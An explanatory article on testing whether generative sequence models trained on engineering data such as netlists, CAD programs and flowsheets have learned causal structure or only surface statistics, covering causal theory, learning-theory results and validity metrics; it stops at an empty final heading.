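# Testing whether a generative model has learned causal structure or surface statistics

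## What the question asks

A generative sequence model is a computer program that learns to predict the next element of a sequence and makes new sequences by repeating that prediction. Chatbots run on such models. Engineers have also trained them on structured engineering data, which describes designs or system behaviour in a formal notation, such as circuit descriptions, programs for computer-aided design (CAD), diagrams of chemical plants and simulated trajectories. Such a model can produce a circuit that nobody had drawn before and that works in simulation. The model may have learned what causes what in a circuit, or it may be reproducing patterns common in the circuits it was trained on. Both explanations predict the same output for most ordinary requests, so good output alone does not show which is right.

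In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model of the board game Othello might perform well because of "surface statistics", which they described as "a long list of correlations that do not reflect a causal model" of whatever produces the sequence. In engineering data, surface statistics are regularities in how the training examples look or co-occur. Causal structure is which quantities in a system determine which others, and by what rule. An engineer who knows it can work out the effect of changing one of those quantities.

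### From a design to a sequence

Take a voltage divider: two resistors in series across a supply, with the output at the point between them. An engineer describes it to a circuit simulator as a netlist, a list of the components with their connections and values:

```
V1 in 0 10
R1 in out 6k
R2 out 0 4k
```

Each line of a netlist gives a part's label, the two nodes (connection points) that it joins, and its value. The example in the GNU circuit simulator's manual is `R29 6 8 22k`, a 22 kΩ resistor between nodes 6 and 8. Node 0 is ground, at zero volts. In the *Tutorial* for ngspice, an open-source simulator, three typed commands load a voltage-divider netlist, solve it and print the output voltage, 0.667 V. A sequence model gets only the text, without the circuit laws that are built into the simulator.

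Before training, a tokeniser cuts that text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with a number. Vocabularies vary a good deal. In *ARCS* (2026), a circuit generator with 706 tokens, the sequence for a buck converter (a circuit that steps a voltage down) opens with the specification (12 V in, 5 V out and 1 A) and continues with the parts, each followed by a single token for its value. Gao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AnalogGenie*, used 1,029 tokens, most of which stand for one pin of one device. Their sequence is a walk through the wiring that starts at ground, crosses every connection once in each direction and returns there. It omits component values, so a model trained only on those sequences could not learn how a divider's output depends on its resistances.

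A CAD model is often a program. In *Zero-to-CAD*, Ataei, Askari and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate about a million such programs. One builds a mounting plate: it sets a length of 60, a width of 40 and a thickness of 8, draws a rectangle, extrudes it into a slab, rounds the corners, joins on a rib, then cuts a central hole, a slot and four mounting holes. Running the program produces the solid, but an operation in the text may leave the solid unchanged. The rib here is as thick as the plate and lies entirely within its outline, so joining it on adds no material. The program still passed the checks, which tested whether the code ran, whether it produced one well-formed, connected solid, and whether that solid could be exported.

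A chemical plant is usually drawn as a flowsheet, which shows the equipment and the streams that connect it. *Learning from flowsheets* (Vogel, Schulze Balhorn and Schweidtmann, 2022) trained a model on flowsheets written as text. In this notation, `(raw)(hex)(dist)[{tout}(prod)]{bout}(prod)` means that a raw material passes through a heat exchanger into a distillation column, whose top and bottom outlets each lead to a product. Square brackets mark a branch, numbers mark the two ends of a recycle stream, and each piece of equipment is one token.

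Simulated motion needs one more step, because positions are continuous. For their model of planetary orbits, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, recorded the coordinates of the planets and sun at regular intervals, in sequences of 1,000 observations. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) describes how these coordinates became tokens. The range from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun) was divided into 7,000 equal bins, and each coordinate became the number of its bin. A planet at x = 1 falls in bin 3,570. Before training, the model has no information that bin 3,571 is adjacent to bin 3,570, because every bin starts as an unrelated random vector.

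### Training and sampling

The model assigns a probability to each possible next token given the tokens so far. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole sequence:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce the average surprise at the tokens that actually came next:

Loss = −(1/n) · Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

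A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, while one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69. Papers often report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The formula has no term for voltage or for whether a circuit works. Training rewards knowledge of a physical law if it helps to predict the next token, but it gives the same reward to any other rule that predicts the token equally well.

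To make a new design, a program draws a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it and predicts the next one, until it draws an end marker. The rule for choosing tokens affects which designs it produces. *AnalogToBi* (2026), another circuit generator, samples at a "temperature" of 0.7. A temperature below 1 favours likely tokens, so a choice between two tokens at 80% and 20% becomes roughly 88% and 12%. In some runs, Vogel and colleagues kept only the smallest set of tokens with a combined probability of at least 0.9. In others they used beam search, which follows several partial sequences at once to find the most likely complete sequence, and this gave them short flowsheets of common units. Settings like these shift output towards what was frequent in training, so a batch of samples mostly shows how the model behaves on familiar kinds of design.

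### Three kinds of regularity

Notation rules, physical laws and designers' habits all create regularities in an engineering archive, and the training text does not label each regularity with its source.

The notation determines which strings are well formed. A resistor line needs two nodes and a value, and every bracket in a flowsheet string needs its partner. Much of the variation in the text has no physical meaning. An engineer can reorder the lines of a netlist or rename its devices, and the circuit stays the same. Some developers try to teach models this directly. *ARCS* shuffles the order of components in its training sequences, and *AnalogToBi* renames devices.

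Physical laws, such as Ohm's law or the conservation of charge, hold for anything anyone builds, but a grammatically correct string can still describe something they rule out. For example, Vogel and colleagues generated a well-formed flowsheet that put a compressor, a machine for gases, on the bottom outlet of a distillation column, where liquid comes out.

Designers' habits are choices they could have made differently. Ataei and colleagues wrote some of theirs down as instructions to the language model that produced their parts: make the largest dimension 100 units, and prefer symmetric layouts unless there is a clear functional reason not to. A model trained on those parts will encounter the 100-unit scale repeatedly, though physics doesn't require it. Nobody has listed the habits reflected in archives of human work, and many are harder to recognise as habits because they have sensible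 reasons that the text leaves out.

### One archive, two rules

Suppose a firm keeps an archive of voltage dividers that records each one as a short sequence of its input voltage, two resistances and measured output, such as 10 V, 6 kΩ, 4 kΩ, 4 V. The input is always 10 V, and the firm's designers always pick resistances that add up to 10 kΩ. They may do this because the divider then draws a steady 1 mA, which suits their power supplies, but the sequences don't record the reason.

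A model trained on this archive soon predicts R2 perfectly. After 6 kΩ comes 4 kΩ, after 3 kΩ comes 7 kΩ. That takes no electrical knowledge, only the habit. The last token, the output voltage, is where the physics comes in, and there the model could use the law of the divider

Vout = Vin · R2 / (R1 + R2)

or the shortcut

Vout = Vin · R2 / 10 kΩ.

Since R1 + R2 is 10 kΩ in every archived case, the two give the same number every time. They part company only on dividers that break the habit:

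| R1 | R2 | In the archive? | Law | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kΩ | 2 kΩ | yes | 2 V | 2 V |
| 6 kΩ | 4 kΩ | yes | 4 V | 4 V |
| 12 kΩ | 4 kΩ | no | 2.5 V | 4 V |
| 1 kΩ | 1 kΩ | no | 5 V | 1 V |

The shortcut is off by a factor of (R1 + R2)/10 kΩ. This factor is 1.6 for 12 kΩ and 4 kΩ, but only 1.01 for resistances that add up to 10.1 kΩ, so a tester who tried only totals that close to the archive's could easily mistake the error for rounding. Another shortcut, Vout = Vin · (1 − R1/10 kΩ), also agrees with every record, but for the 12 kΩ case it gives −2 V, which no pair of resistors can produce from a positive supply.

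A model that follows the law and one that follows the shortcut can assign the same probabilities to archived sequences, which gives them the same loss.

A model of this archive might produce a divider in any of three ways. It might copy, returning 6 kΩ, 4 kΩ and 4 V because that record was in the training set. It might generalise by habit and produce 3.7 kΩ, 6.3 kΩ and 6.3 V, which is electrically correct but appears nowhere in the archive. Or it might generalise by mechanism and also get 12 kΩ and 4 kΩ right. A novel output rules out only copying, at least of whole records. A single model can also mix the three, copying common designs and generalising elsewhere.

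How much mechanism a model needs depends on what people want to ask it. Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be, even if Kepler never saw it, but they do not give the force on it. Newton's laws give both. Vafa and colleagues found that their model predicted orbits accurately without having learned Newton's laws. They formally define a world model as a set of states and a rule that assigns each input to a state, where the right answer depends only on the state. Two netlists that list the same divider's parts in a different order describe the same state, so a model that has captured the world model should give the same voltage for both.

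### Why the equation is not enough

A model can have the correct equation without having causal structure, because an equation can be solved for any of its variables and does not specify which ones cause the others.

If an outside source holds the output of the archived divider (R1 = 6 kΩ, R2 = 4 kΩ) at 7 V, solving the divider formula for R2 gives 14 kΩ, although the resistor is still 4 kΩ. The currents change to 0.5 mA through R1 and 1.75 mA through R2, and the outside source supplies the difference. Ohm's law still holds for each resistor, but the divider formula no longer applies because it assumes that no current flows in the output wire.

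Holding the output at 7 V is an intervention. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines intervening on a variable as overriding the equation that normally sets it and leaving the other equations unchanged. Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, calls this surgery on equations and illustrates it with two components. One doubles its input, Y = 2X, and the next adds one, Z = Y + 1. Setting Y to 0 makes Z equal 1 and leaves X unchanged. If the same equations described a device wired in the opposite direction, from Z through Y to X, setting Y to 0 would make X equal 0 and leave Z unchanged. Both devices have the same equations, so choosing which one to remove requires the circuit diagram, not just algebra. For Pearl, Y is a cause of Z if manipulating Y can change Z.

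It is still valid to run an equation backwards. Designers who want 4 V routinely solve for the resistance that gives it. A generator like *ARCS* also has to go from the wanted output to the parts, because its sequences put the specification first. The order of the tokens therefore doesn't show the order of causes, and a model can be good at choosing R2 for a given output and still be wrong about what happens when someone forces that output.

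A counterfactual is about what would have happened in one particular case had one quantity been different. The divider with R1 = 6 kΩ and R2 = 4 kΩ gave 4 V. Had R2 been 9 kΩ, with R1 still 6 kΩ, the output would have been 6 V. The shortcut gives 9 V, which is the output of the archived dividers with a 9 kΩ R2, because their designers all paired it with a 1 kΩ R1. Pearl calls this the difference between seeing and doing. Someone who sees R2 = 9 kΩ in the archive can infer that R1 is 1 kΩ, but swapping in a 9 kΩ resistor by hand leaves R1 unchanged. The shortcut therefore describes the archive accurately but fails once someone changes a part.

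Several tests could distinguish the law from the shortcut. An examiner can test the model on dividers whose resistances do not add up to 10 kΩ, or change one resistor and compare the predictions. They can also look inside the model for a quantity that tracks R1 + R2 and alter it, or retrain the model to predict something new, such as the current. Finally, they can give the model a specification that the shortcut cannot meet and build the circuit it proposes.

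## What training data can and cannot settle

The archive of voltage dividers fits both the law and the shortcut because the dividers' designers shared one habit. Data from a wider range of dividers would distinguish the two. Other causal questions stay open no matter how many records of the same kind a model sees, even when only two variables are involved.

### Two mechanisms with the same data

Suppose a plant logs two quantities, X and Y, each averaging 0. In the first plant X drives Y. X follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and

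Y = 0.8X + noise, where the noise is also normal, with variance 0.36.

The variance of Y is then 0.8² + 0.36 = 1, and the covariance of X and Y is 0.8. In the second plant, Y causes X. Y has variance 1, and X = 0.8Y + noise, where the noise variance is again 0.36. Both variances are still 1 and the covariance is still 0.8. Those numbers and the two averages determine a two-variable normal distribution, so the two plants produce statistically identical logs.

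A sequence model trained on either log learns that Y averages 1.6 when X is 2, which is the forecast with the smallest squared error in both plants. But if an operator sets X to 2 by hand, the expected value of Y is 1.6 in the first plant and 0 in the second, where X has no influence on Y. In a third plant, a hidden quantity Z could drive both X and Y (X = 0.894Z + noise, and the same for Y, with noise variances of 0.2), and the log would look the same.

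| Mechanism | Expected Y when the log shows X = 2 | Expected Y after setting X to 2 | Expected X after setting Y to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X drives Y | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Y drives X | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Hidden Z drives both | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

If the noise were not normally distributed, an analyst who assumed a linear mechanism, no hidden cause, and noise independent of the cause could sometimes work out the causal direction from the log. The analyst would need to get those assumptions from somewhere other than the log.

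In a real plant, the correlation between coolant flow and temperature in the log can have the opposite sign from the causal effect. When a reactor heats up, its controller opens the coolant valve, so high coolant flow and high temperature may appear together. But when an operator opens the valve by hand, the reactor cools. A model that predicts a hot reactor from high coolant flow is forecasting well, but an operator who took that forecast as advice would close the valve to cool the reactor and make it hotter.

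Bynum and Cho (2024), in *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, used the same language model, GPT-2, to produce 1,000 observations under each of two contradictory causal diagrams, which they specified themselves. In the first diagram, the weather influenced both a person's choice between the gym and an outdoor run and the change in their marathon time. In the second, those two variables influenced the weather. For each variable, GPT-2 saw only the sentences describing its direct causes and chose among fixed completions. Holding the weather fixed weakened the correlation between exercise and marathon time under the first diagram and strengthened it under the second, as the diagrams require.

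### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this, the causal hierarchy theorem, in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They sort questions into three layers, from observations at the bottom through interventions to counterfactuals at the top. For almost every system, complete information at one layer leaves some questions at the higher layers unanswered. "Complete" means the exact probabilities, as if from unlimited data, so more data from the same layer or more computing power doesn't help.

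The theorem applies to any system that a structural causal model can describe, meaning one in which a fixed function computes each variable from its causes and from random background factors. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a system drawn at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of being one. Engineers don't draw their systems at random, so a designed system could conceivably be an exception. The theorem shows only that the data leave some higher-layer questions unsettled, and it assumes that the learner has no other information about the mechanism.

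Even a perfect randomised trial can't always show how a treatment affected an individual case. Suppose a trial finds that 50% of circuit boards fail a humidity test with a coating and 50% fail without it. The coating may make no difference to any board, or it may save every board that would have failed and ruin every board that would have passed. The trial would give the same result either way, so it can't settle whether the coating ruined a particular board.

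Partial knowledge of the mechanism can fill some of these gaps. An engineer who knows from the piping that X drives Y, with no hidden common cause, can read the 1.6 directly from the log. Bareinboim and colleagues develop rules for determining when a causal diagram and observational data are together enough to answer a causal question. They also quote the field's adage "no causes-in, no causes-out", meaning that causal conclusions require causal assumptions.

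### What success under changed conditions implies

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) assumed that an agent already copes with changed conditions and asked what it must have learned. An agent here is any system that makes decisions based on what it observes, and its regret is how far its expected score falls below the best achievable.

Their premises are demanding. The agent must make a single decision that does not alter the environment. Prediction and many generative tasks fit this description, but controlling an industrial plant does not. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the agent could ignore the environment. Regret must also stay low under every "local intervention" on every environment variable, and under every random mixture of these interventions. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that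 does not depend on the other variables, for example by fixing it or adding a constant. The agent is told what has changed but is not retrained.

Under those premises, an outsider who knows the variables and the scoring rule can reconstruct the causal diagram and its probabilities from the agent's decisions alone. The reconstruction covers every variable that influences the score, and it is exact if the agent is optimal. If the agent has small regret, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to that regret, and weak causal links may go undetected. Like the hierarchy theorem, this result has finely tuned exceptions, such as a variable that changes only the spread of another and never affects the average score.

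The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. For example, let an agent bet on whether an alarm will sound, scoring 1 for a correct bet. An investigator wants to know p, the probability that the alarm sounds when someone forces a certain valve open. She tells the agent that with probability q someone has forced the valve open, and that otherwise someone has disabled the alarm. A bet on the alarm wins with probability qp and a bet on silence with probability 1 − qp. The better bet therefore switches at

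q = 1/(2p).

If the agent switches at q = 0.625, p is 0.8. When p is below one half, the investigator uses an alarm forced on instead of off. She repeats the procedure with the valve forced shut, and if p is then 0.3, the valve affects the alarm. The full proof applies this method first to the variables that affect the score directly and then works back through their causes.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables. They allowed the simulated agent a regret of up to 30% of the difference in expected score between its two options. The method still found the right causal structure about 90% of the time, so the result doesn't depend on a perfect agent.

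It is less clear how far this result applies to an actual generator. The authors point out that deep learning draws on many inductive biases, the kinds of rule a learner tends to adopt when its data allow several, and that in many real tasks these may be enough for low regret without any causal knowledge. Their theorem excludes that possibility only for an agent that copes with the whole set of changes. A circuit generator that passes on three unfamiliar supply voltages falls far short of that condition. The authors expect robustness to a narrower set of changes to imply some causal knowledge, but less complete knowledge.

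The theorem shows that someone could compute the causal model from the agent's behaviour, but it leaves open how a network stores that model. It also doesn't guarantee that training will produce an agent that has learned the model. Richens and Everitt note that if the training data and the learner's assumptions together don't determine the causal model, the agent can't learn it and can't generalise in the required way either. *General Agents Need World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) later extended the approach to agents that act over many steps, and showed that competence at long enough goals requires a predictive model of what actions do.

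### Data that contain interventions

Engineers can often do better than passive observation. Someone running a circuit simulator can draw R1 and R2 independently from 1 to 20 kΩ, which gives dividers with total resistances from 2 to 40 kΩ. The shortcut predicts most of these badly, so training penalises it. Because each resistance was drawn at random, the outputs that appear with a given R2 in the data are also the outputs that would result from setting R2 to that value.

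This advantage is easy to lose. If the engineer saves only the dividers that turn 10 V into 4 V, R1 is 1.5 times R2 in every saved record, and a model can again predict one from the other without any electrical knowledge. A sweep also contains no information about the effects of quantities that nobody varied. And because its data come from the simulator's equations, a model trained on them can't learn whatever those equations leave out.

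Test and repair records contain interventions on real hardware, such as a swapped resistor followed by a new measurement. But technicians don't pick units at random. They replace pumps in plants that already have problems, so a log may show more failures after pump replacements than in plants that kept their old pumps, even if every new pump helped. Before-and-after measurements on the same unit are much more useful than a record of the repair alone, though the unit's condition may have changed between measurements for other reasons.

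Known physics helps most. Bareinboim and colleagues observe that when scientists know the mechanisms, as in Newtonian physics, they can compute any causal answer they want. A developer can build part of this into a generator, for instance by letting it propose resistances while a fixed formula calculates the voltage. That generator can't use the shortcut for the voltage, but it may still always choose resistances that add up to 10 kΩ.

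An archive of finished human designs usually has none of this, because designers choose each part to suit the others and discard most of the versions that fail.

### Flowsheets without the chemistry

Archives can also leave out the variables that decide the answer, as happened with early models of chemical plants. The flowsheet model of Vogel and colleagues learned from about 8,000 process layouts in a text notation called SFILES 2.0, which left out compositions, temperatures and pressures. Only 223 of the layouts came from real simulation files. There was no public database of flowsheets, so Vogel and colleagues wrote a program that generated the other 7,953 by choosing each next stage of the process with fixed probabilities. In that part of the data, the program's probability table, rather than the chemistry, determined whether a reactor followed a heater.

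The model learned the notation well. Given an unfinished absorption column, it could add the missing streams and close a recycle loop. After training on synthetic flowsheets alone, its perplexity was 2.47 on unseen synthetic flowsheets and 25.91 on unseen real ones. Further training on real flowsheets lowered its perplexity on real ones to 4.75, though that test set contained only 22 flowsheets. Training on layouts alone improved prediction, but the authors judged the completed flowsheets "not yet meaningful for practical applications" and named the missing process information as a central limitation.

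In *Towards automatic generation of control structures for Process Flow Diagrams*, Hirtreiter, Schulze Balhorn and Schweidtmann (2022) gave a model the harder task of adding controllers to diagrams that had none. They counted a success if any of the model's five best attempts matched the reference diagram exactly. The success rate on synthetic diagrams was 0.9% after training on 1,000 examples, 74.8% after 10,000 and 89.2% after 100,000. On real diagrams it was 0%, even after further training on 250 of them. Exact matching is strict, since several control schemes can suit the same plant, and the real diagrams also used a much larger vocabulary. Still, they explained the success on synthetic diagrams by saying that the model "essentially exploits common patterns in the data". They also warned that a control scheme can look correct on the diagram and be wrong for the mixture in the column.

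*Graph-to-SFILES* (Schulze Balhorn, Degens and Schweidtmann, 2026), a later paper from the same group, gave the model the plant as a graph, so that it no longer had to infer from brackets and numbers which units were connected. With 1,000 training examples, the graph-based model succeeded within five attempts 28.4% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the older text-based model. With 100,000 examples, the text-based model did better, at 89.2% against 79.0%. Supplying the connections therefore helped when there was little training data but not when there was a lot. Results on real diagrams were again very poor.

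In one example from Schulze Balhorn and colleagues, the model made an error that more data could not fix. It put a temperature controller on a reactor where the reference diagram had only a temperature indicator. An indicator is enough for an adiabatic reactor, which exchanges no heat with its surroundings, but a reactor that does exchange heat needs a controller. The input didn't show which kind it was. If half the reactors in such a dataset were of each kind and their diagrams looked the same, the best possible model would get that symbol right half the time, however many diagrams it was trained on. They conclude that the highest achievable score for a single attempt is well below 100%. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 examples raised their best model's score on that measure only from 41.9% to 46.1%. Their dataset still had no operating conditions, and they left open whether the model could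 learn from that information if it were included.

### Valid output without the full rules

The flowsheet models wrote mostly well-formed strings long before their designs were usable. Two results in learning theory help explain why correct-looking output is easier to achieve, even for a learner with unlimited time.

Gold (1967), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, imagined a learner that knows a list of possible languages, each a set of strings, and sees examples from one of them. The examples may come in any order, but every string in the language eventually appears. After each example, the learner guesses the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is correct. Gold proved that for many simple lists, no learner is guaranteed to succeed.

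In this example, the strings are circuits, and every language on the list allows resistor ladders of any length. One language also allows capacitor ladders of a single stage, another allows up to two stages, and so on, and a final language allows any number. A learner trained on capacitor ladders of up to five stages can't determine whether five is the limit. If it concludes that the limit is five, a six-stage ladder may later contradict it, but if it concludes that there is no limit when the true limit is five, no later example will reveal the error.

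*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) keeps Gold's setting but changes the goal. The learner has to produce new strings that belong to the language, but it doesn't have to identify the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that this is possible for any list of infinite languages, even an infinitely long one. After some finite number of examples, everything the learner produces is new and valid. In the ladder example, the learner can do this by producing longer and longer resistor ladders without capacitors. It would then be right every time without ever finding the capacitor limit. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that a generator may have to give up breadth to stay valid.

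Neither proof establishes how many examples a learner needs, and their setting is very different from that of a real network trained on noisy files. In both, "valid" means only that a string belongs to the language. Gold also considered a learner that sees labelled examples of strings outside the language, which makes identification possible for a far wider range of lists. For example, a single six-stage capacitor ladder marked "not allowed" rules out "any length" and every limit above five. Archives of finished designs rarely contain such an entry, but test records often do.

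## Checking generated designs against rules and physical laws

Archives may rarely label a design "not allowed", but engineers have written many of their rules into software that can label any number of generated designs. These checks are easy to run and are usually a developer's first test. The meaning of a pass depends on how strong the check is and whether the model or other software made the design obey the rule.

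### Five levels of check

The weakest check is whether the sequence parses. A parser reads the text using the notation's grammar and stops at anything it cannot interpret, such as a resistor with only one node. A generated CAD program passes the equivalent check if it runs to the end without an error.

Next, the parts have to connect legally. An electrical rule check turns a netlist into a graph and looks for faults such as an unconnected pin or two outputs driving the same wire. For mechanical design, several research groups use toy bricks as a simple test case. Their software marks the unit cubes each brick fills and flags any cube filled twice.

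The geometry also has to be a proper solid. CAD systems usually store a part as a boundary representation, or B-rep, which lists the faces, edges and corners that enclose it. *Towards Valid B-Rep Generation* (2026) sets out the usual conditions: every edge joins exactly two faces, the surface has no openings, and the loop of edges around each face runs in a consistent direction without crossing itself. Deleting one face of a cube leaves four edges with only one face each, so the check fails. Geometric limits also apply to the transistors in a circuit netlist. *A flexible language model-assisted electronic design automation framework* (2026) reports amplifier designs that failed because their transistors' widths, lengths or areas were outside the range that the device models allow.

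A stronger check is whether a simulator can run the design. A circuit simulator writes an equation for each node and solves them together. If a node connects to the rest of the circuit only through capacitors, the equations do not determine its steady voltage, and the solver may stop with an error. A finite-element program, which divides a mechanical part into small pieces and calculates how far each one moves under load, may also fail if nothing holds the part in place, because the equations do not determine its position.

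The strongest checks require a design to obey conservation laws and load limits. *HWE-Bench* (2026), a test of circuit-board design, simulates each generated circuit over time. The circuit passes only if no part is exposed to an overvoltage or a short-circuit current, the logic doesn't lock up, and every test point meets its criteria. *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text* (Pun, Deng and colleagues, 2025) searches for a set of forces that keeps every brick still, then compares the friction those forces require with what the joints can supply.

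Passing one level says nothing about the levels above it, and even a design that passes all five may be useless for its purpose.

### Violation rates and residuals

A violation rate is the share of generated designs that break a stated rule at least once. The total should include designs that failed an earlier check. Otherwise, a generator could lower its rate by producing more gibberish.

Suppose 1,000 designs contain no violations. A generator with a true rate of p produces 1,000 clean designs in a row with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives

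p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

so the 95% upper bound is about 0.3%. (Dividing 3 by the number of samples gives nearly the same answer.) A firm that went on to generate a million designs could still expect as many as 3,000 bad ones. The bound also assumes that the samples are independent and that later requests resemble the ones in the test. Finding rarer errors takes a deliberate search.

Small errors accumulate over a long sequence. If each of 50 independent steps has a 1% chance of spoiling the design, about 60% of designs are valid (0.99⁵⁰). With 200 steps, 13% are. For 95% of the 50-step designs to be valid, the model would need an error rate of about 0.1% per step. A model can therefore get nearly every step right and still produce few valid designs. *DualBrep* (2026) describes a CAD generator with this problem. It does well on individual surfaces but much worse once software assembles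 them into a closed solid, because a small local error is enough to keep the solid from closing. Real errors are seldom independent, though, because a misplaced part becomes context for the next prediction and may cause further mistakes.

A rule checker can run normally and still miss violations, so *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026), a survey of AI tools for chip and circuit design, recommends testing generated checkers on designs with known violations.

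A violation rate doesn't measure how serious a breach is. For a law in the form of an equation, a physical residual does: put every term on one side and see what is left over. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents flowing into a node equal the currents flowing out. At the output of the voltage divider, the residual is

r = (Vin − Vout)/R1 − Vout/R2

For the 12 kΩ and 4 kΩ divider, the shortcut predicts 4 V. The current in would then be 0.5 mA and the current out 1 mA, a residual of −0.5 mA. The correct 2.5 V gives 0.625 mA on both sides. The shortcut's residual is zero for every divider in the archive, so this check can't detect the shortcut if the model generates only dividers like those.

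This residual tests only voltages that the model itself predicted. A simulator calculates voltages by balancing the currents, so the currents will balance for any circuit it can solve, even a badly designed one.

The brick analysis works a little differently, since nobody predicts the forces. Pun and colleagues let a solver choose them so as to make the leftover force and torque on each brick as small as possible. If some remains, no available set of forces holds the brick up. (The real brick would obey Newton's laws by falling.) Otherwise its stability score is

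s = (F − D)/F

where D is the largest friction force that any of its joints needs and F is the most a joint can supply, which they set at 0.98 N. A brick that needs 0.49 N scores 0.5. One that needs more than 0.98 N scores 0, and a single 0 makes the whole structure unstable.

### Export, closure and resemblance

*HiFi-BRep* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared five CAD generators on whether their outputs would export as standard CAD files and whether the exported parts were closed, proper solids. On DeepCAD, a widely used collection of parts, 92.5% of DTGBrepGen's outputs exported, slightly more than the 90.4% for the paper's own generator. But only 43.2% of DTGBrepGen's outputs were proper solids, compared with 72.2% for the paper's generator.

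On ABC, another collection, the similarity measures also disagreed with the share of outputs that were proper solids. DTGBrepGen's shapes were closer to the reference collection than HiFi-BRep's on all three similarity measures, but 24.9% of its outputs were proper solids, compared with 32.7% for HiFi-BRep.

Validity figures from different papers may not be comparable. *UniBRep* (2026) counts only single solids as valid, while CADDreamer, an earlier system in its comparison, also accepts several solids bundled together. The developers of HoLa, another system, reported 86.4% validity, but its public demo reached only 70.7% on the subset of parts in the UniBRep comparison.

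### Relations between parts of a solid

A solid can be perfectly closed and still have a hole that is out of line with the shaft it should hold. Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *ConCAD*, trained a model to turn a picture of a part into a CAD program, and they devised a score for such relations, the geometric constraint satisfaction rate (G-CSR). Their software first finds the relations in the reference solid, such as cylinders that share an axis, parallel faces and symmetries. It then aligns the generated solid with the reference, pairs up their matching elements within set tolerances, and counts the relations that survive. If the reference has nₖ relations of type k and the output preserves sₖ of them,

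G-CSR = (1/K) · Σ sₖ/nₖ

where K is the number of types present. An output that keeps three of four shared axes and both of two symmetries scores (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875.

The table gives some of their results on DeepCAD. Overlap is the volume the two solids share, divided by the total volume they cover together.

| Model | Outputs that failed to run | Overlap | G-CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2% | 0.599 | 0.879 |
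| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4% | 0.466 | 0.798 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 98% | 0.160 | 0.850 |
| CAD-Coder | 2% | 0.662 | 0.837 |
| ConCAD | 0% | 0.734 | 0.913 |

CAD-Coder, a specialist CAD model, matched the shapes better than the general-purpose GPT-5.6-Sol but preserved fewer relations. Two versions of ConCAD also ranked in opposite order on overlap and G-CSR. The version rewarded for matching relations in the program text, but not for overlap, scored 0.654 on overlap and 0.908 on G-CSR. The version rewarded for overlap but not for relations scored 0.700 and 0.897.

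Qwen3-VL-2B's G-CSR score is misleading because it covers only programs that ran, and 98% of the model's programs failed. The model scores higher than CAD-Coder, but counting each failure as zero would lower its score to about 0.02, against 0.82 for CAD-Coder.

Zhai and colleagues take ConCAD's score as evidence that it captures the designer's intent, and they point out that they didn't train it on G-CSR. However, they rewarded it for matching relations in the code, and G-CSR checks only the finished solid. Two programs can centre the same hole on a 40 mm plate, one by calculating half the width and the other by hard-coding 20 mm. Both get the same score, but only the first keeps the hole centred if someone widens the plate to 60 mm.

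### Shape and field scores in PhysicsBench

*PhysicsBench* (Lee, Jeong and Kang, 2026) ranks 66 models on 28 combinations of engineering dataset and task, with training sets of 20 to 500 examples. Some models generate shapes, and others predict a physical field, such as the air pressure over a car. The shape generators produce images or point clouds (sets of points on a surface) rather than design sequences, so the paper's scoring methods are more relevant to sequence models than its rankings are.

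Two scores measure shape-validity. For manifold-Δ, the software finds each point's 20 nearest neighbours and calculates the share of their spread that lies in the thinnest direction. This share is 0 for a flat patch of surface and one third for a shapeless blob. The score is the difference between the average share for generated shapes and the average for real ones. Uniformity-Δ compares the averages in the same way for how unevenly the points are spaced. The generator AtlasNet made wheels with locally clean surfaces (manifold-Δ of 0.01 to 0.02), but its points bunched along seams, giving a uniformity-Δ of 0.23 to 0.30. Another generator, DeepSDF, had a uniformity-Δ of at most 0.01.

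Field-validity has three scores. Sign agreement is the share of points where the prediction has the right sign. Extremal agreement is the share of the true top 10% of values, by magnitude, that the prediction also places in its top 10%. The modal assurance criterion, from vibration engineering, compares the pattern of two vector fields while ignoring their size:

MAC = |p · q|² / (|p|² |q|²)

where p is the predicted field and q the reference. These scores catch errors that an average can hide. On car aerodynamics with the smallest training set, the model Transolver++ had a larger mean absolute error than LinearNO-Big (13.86 against 12.99, pooled over quantities with different units). Yet it scored higher on sign agreement, 0.70 against 0.64, and on extremal agreement, 0.42 against 0.33. With the largest training set, AB-UPT fitted the data best by R², the share of variation explained, but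 came third in the combined ranking. That ranking mixes error scores with validity scores, so it doesn't show how much of the drop was due to validity.

All five scores compare the output with reference data, and none checks a conservation law. Suppose a model predicts that every point of a loaded bracket moves exactly twice as far as it does. The prediction gets the maximum on all three field-validity scores, although the internal forces corresponding to those displacements would balance twice the actual load. A residual calculated from the force-balance equations would detect this error.

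### When other software enforces the rule

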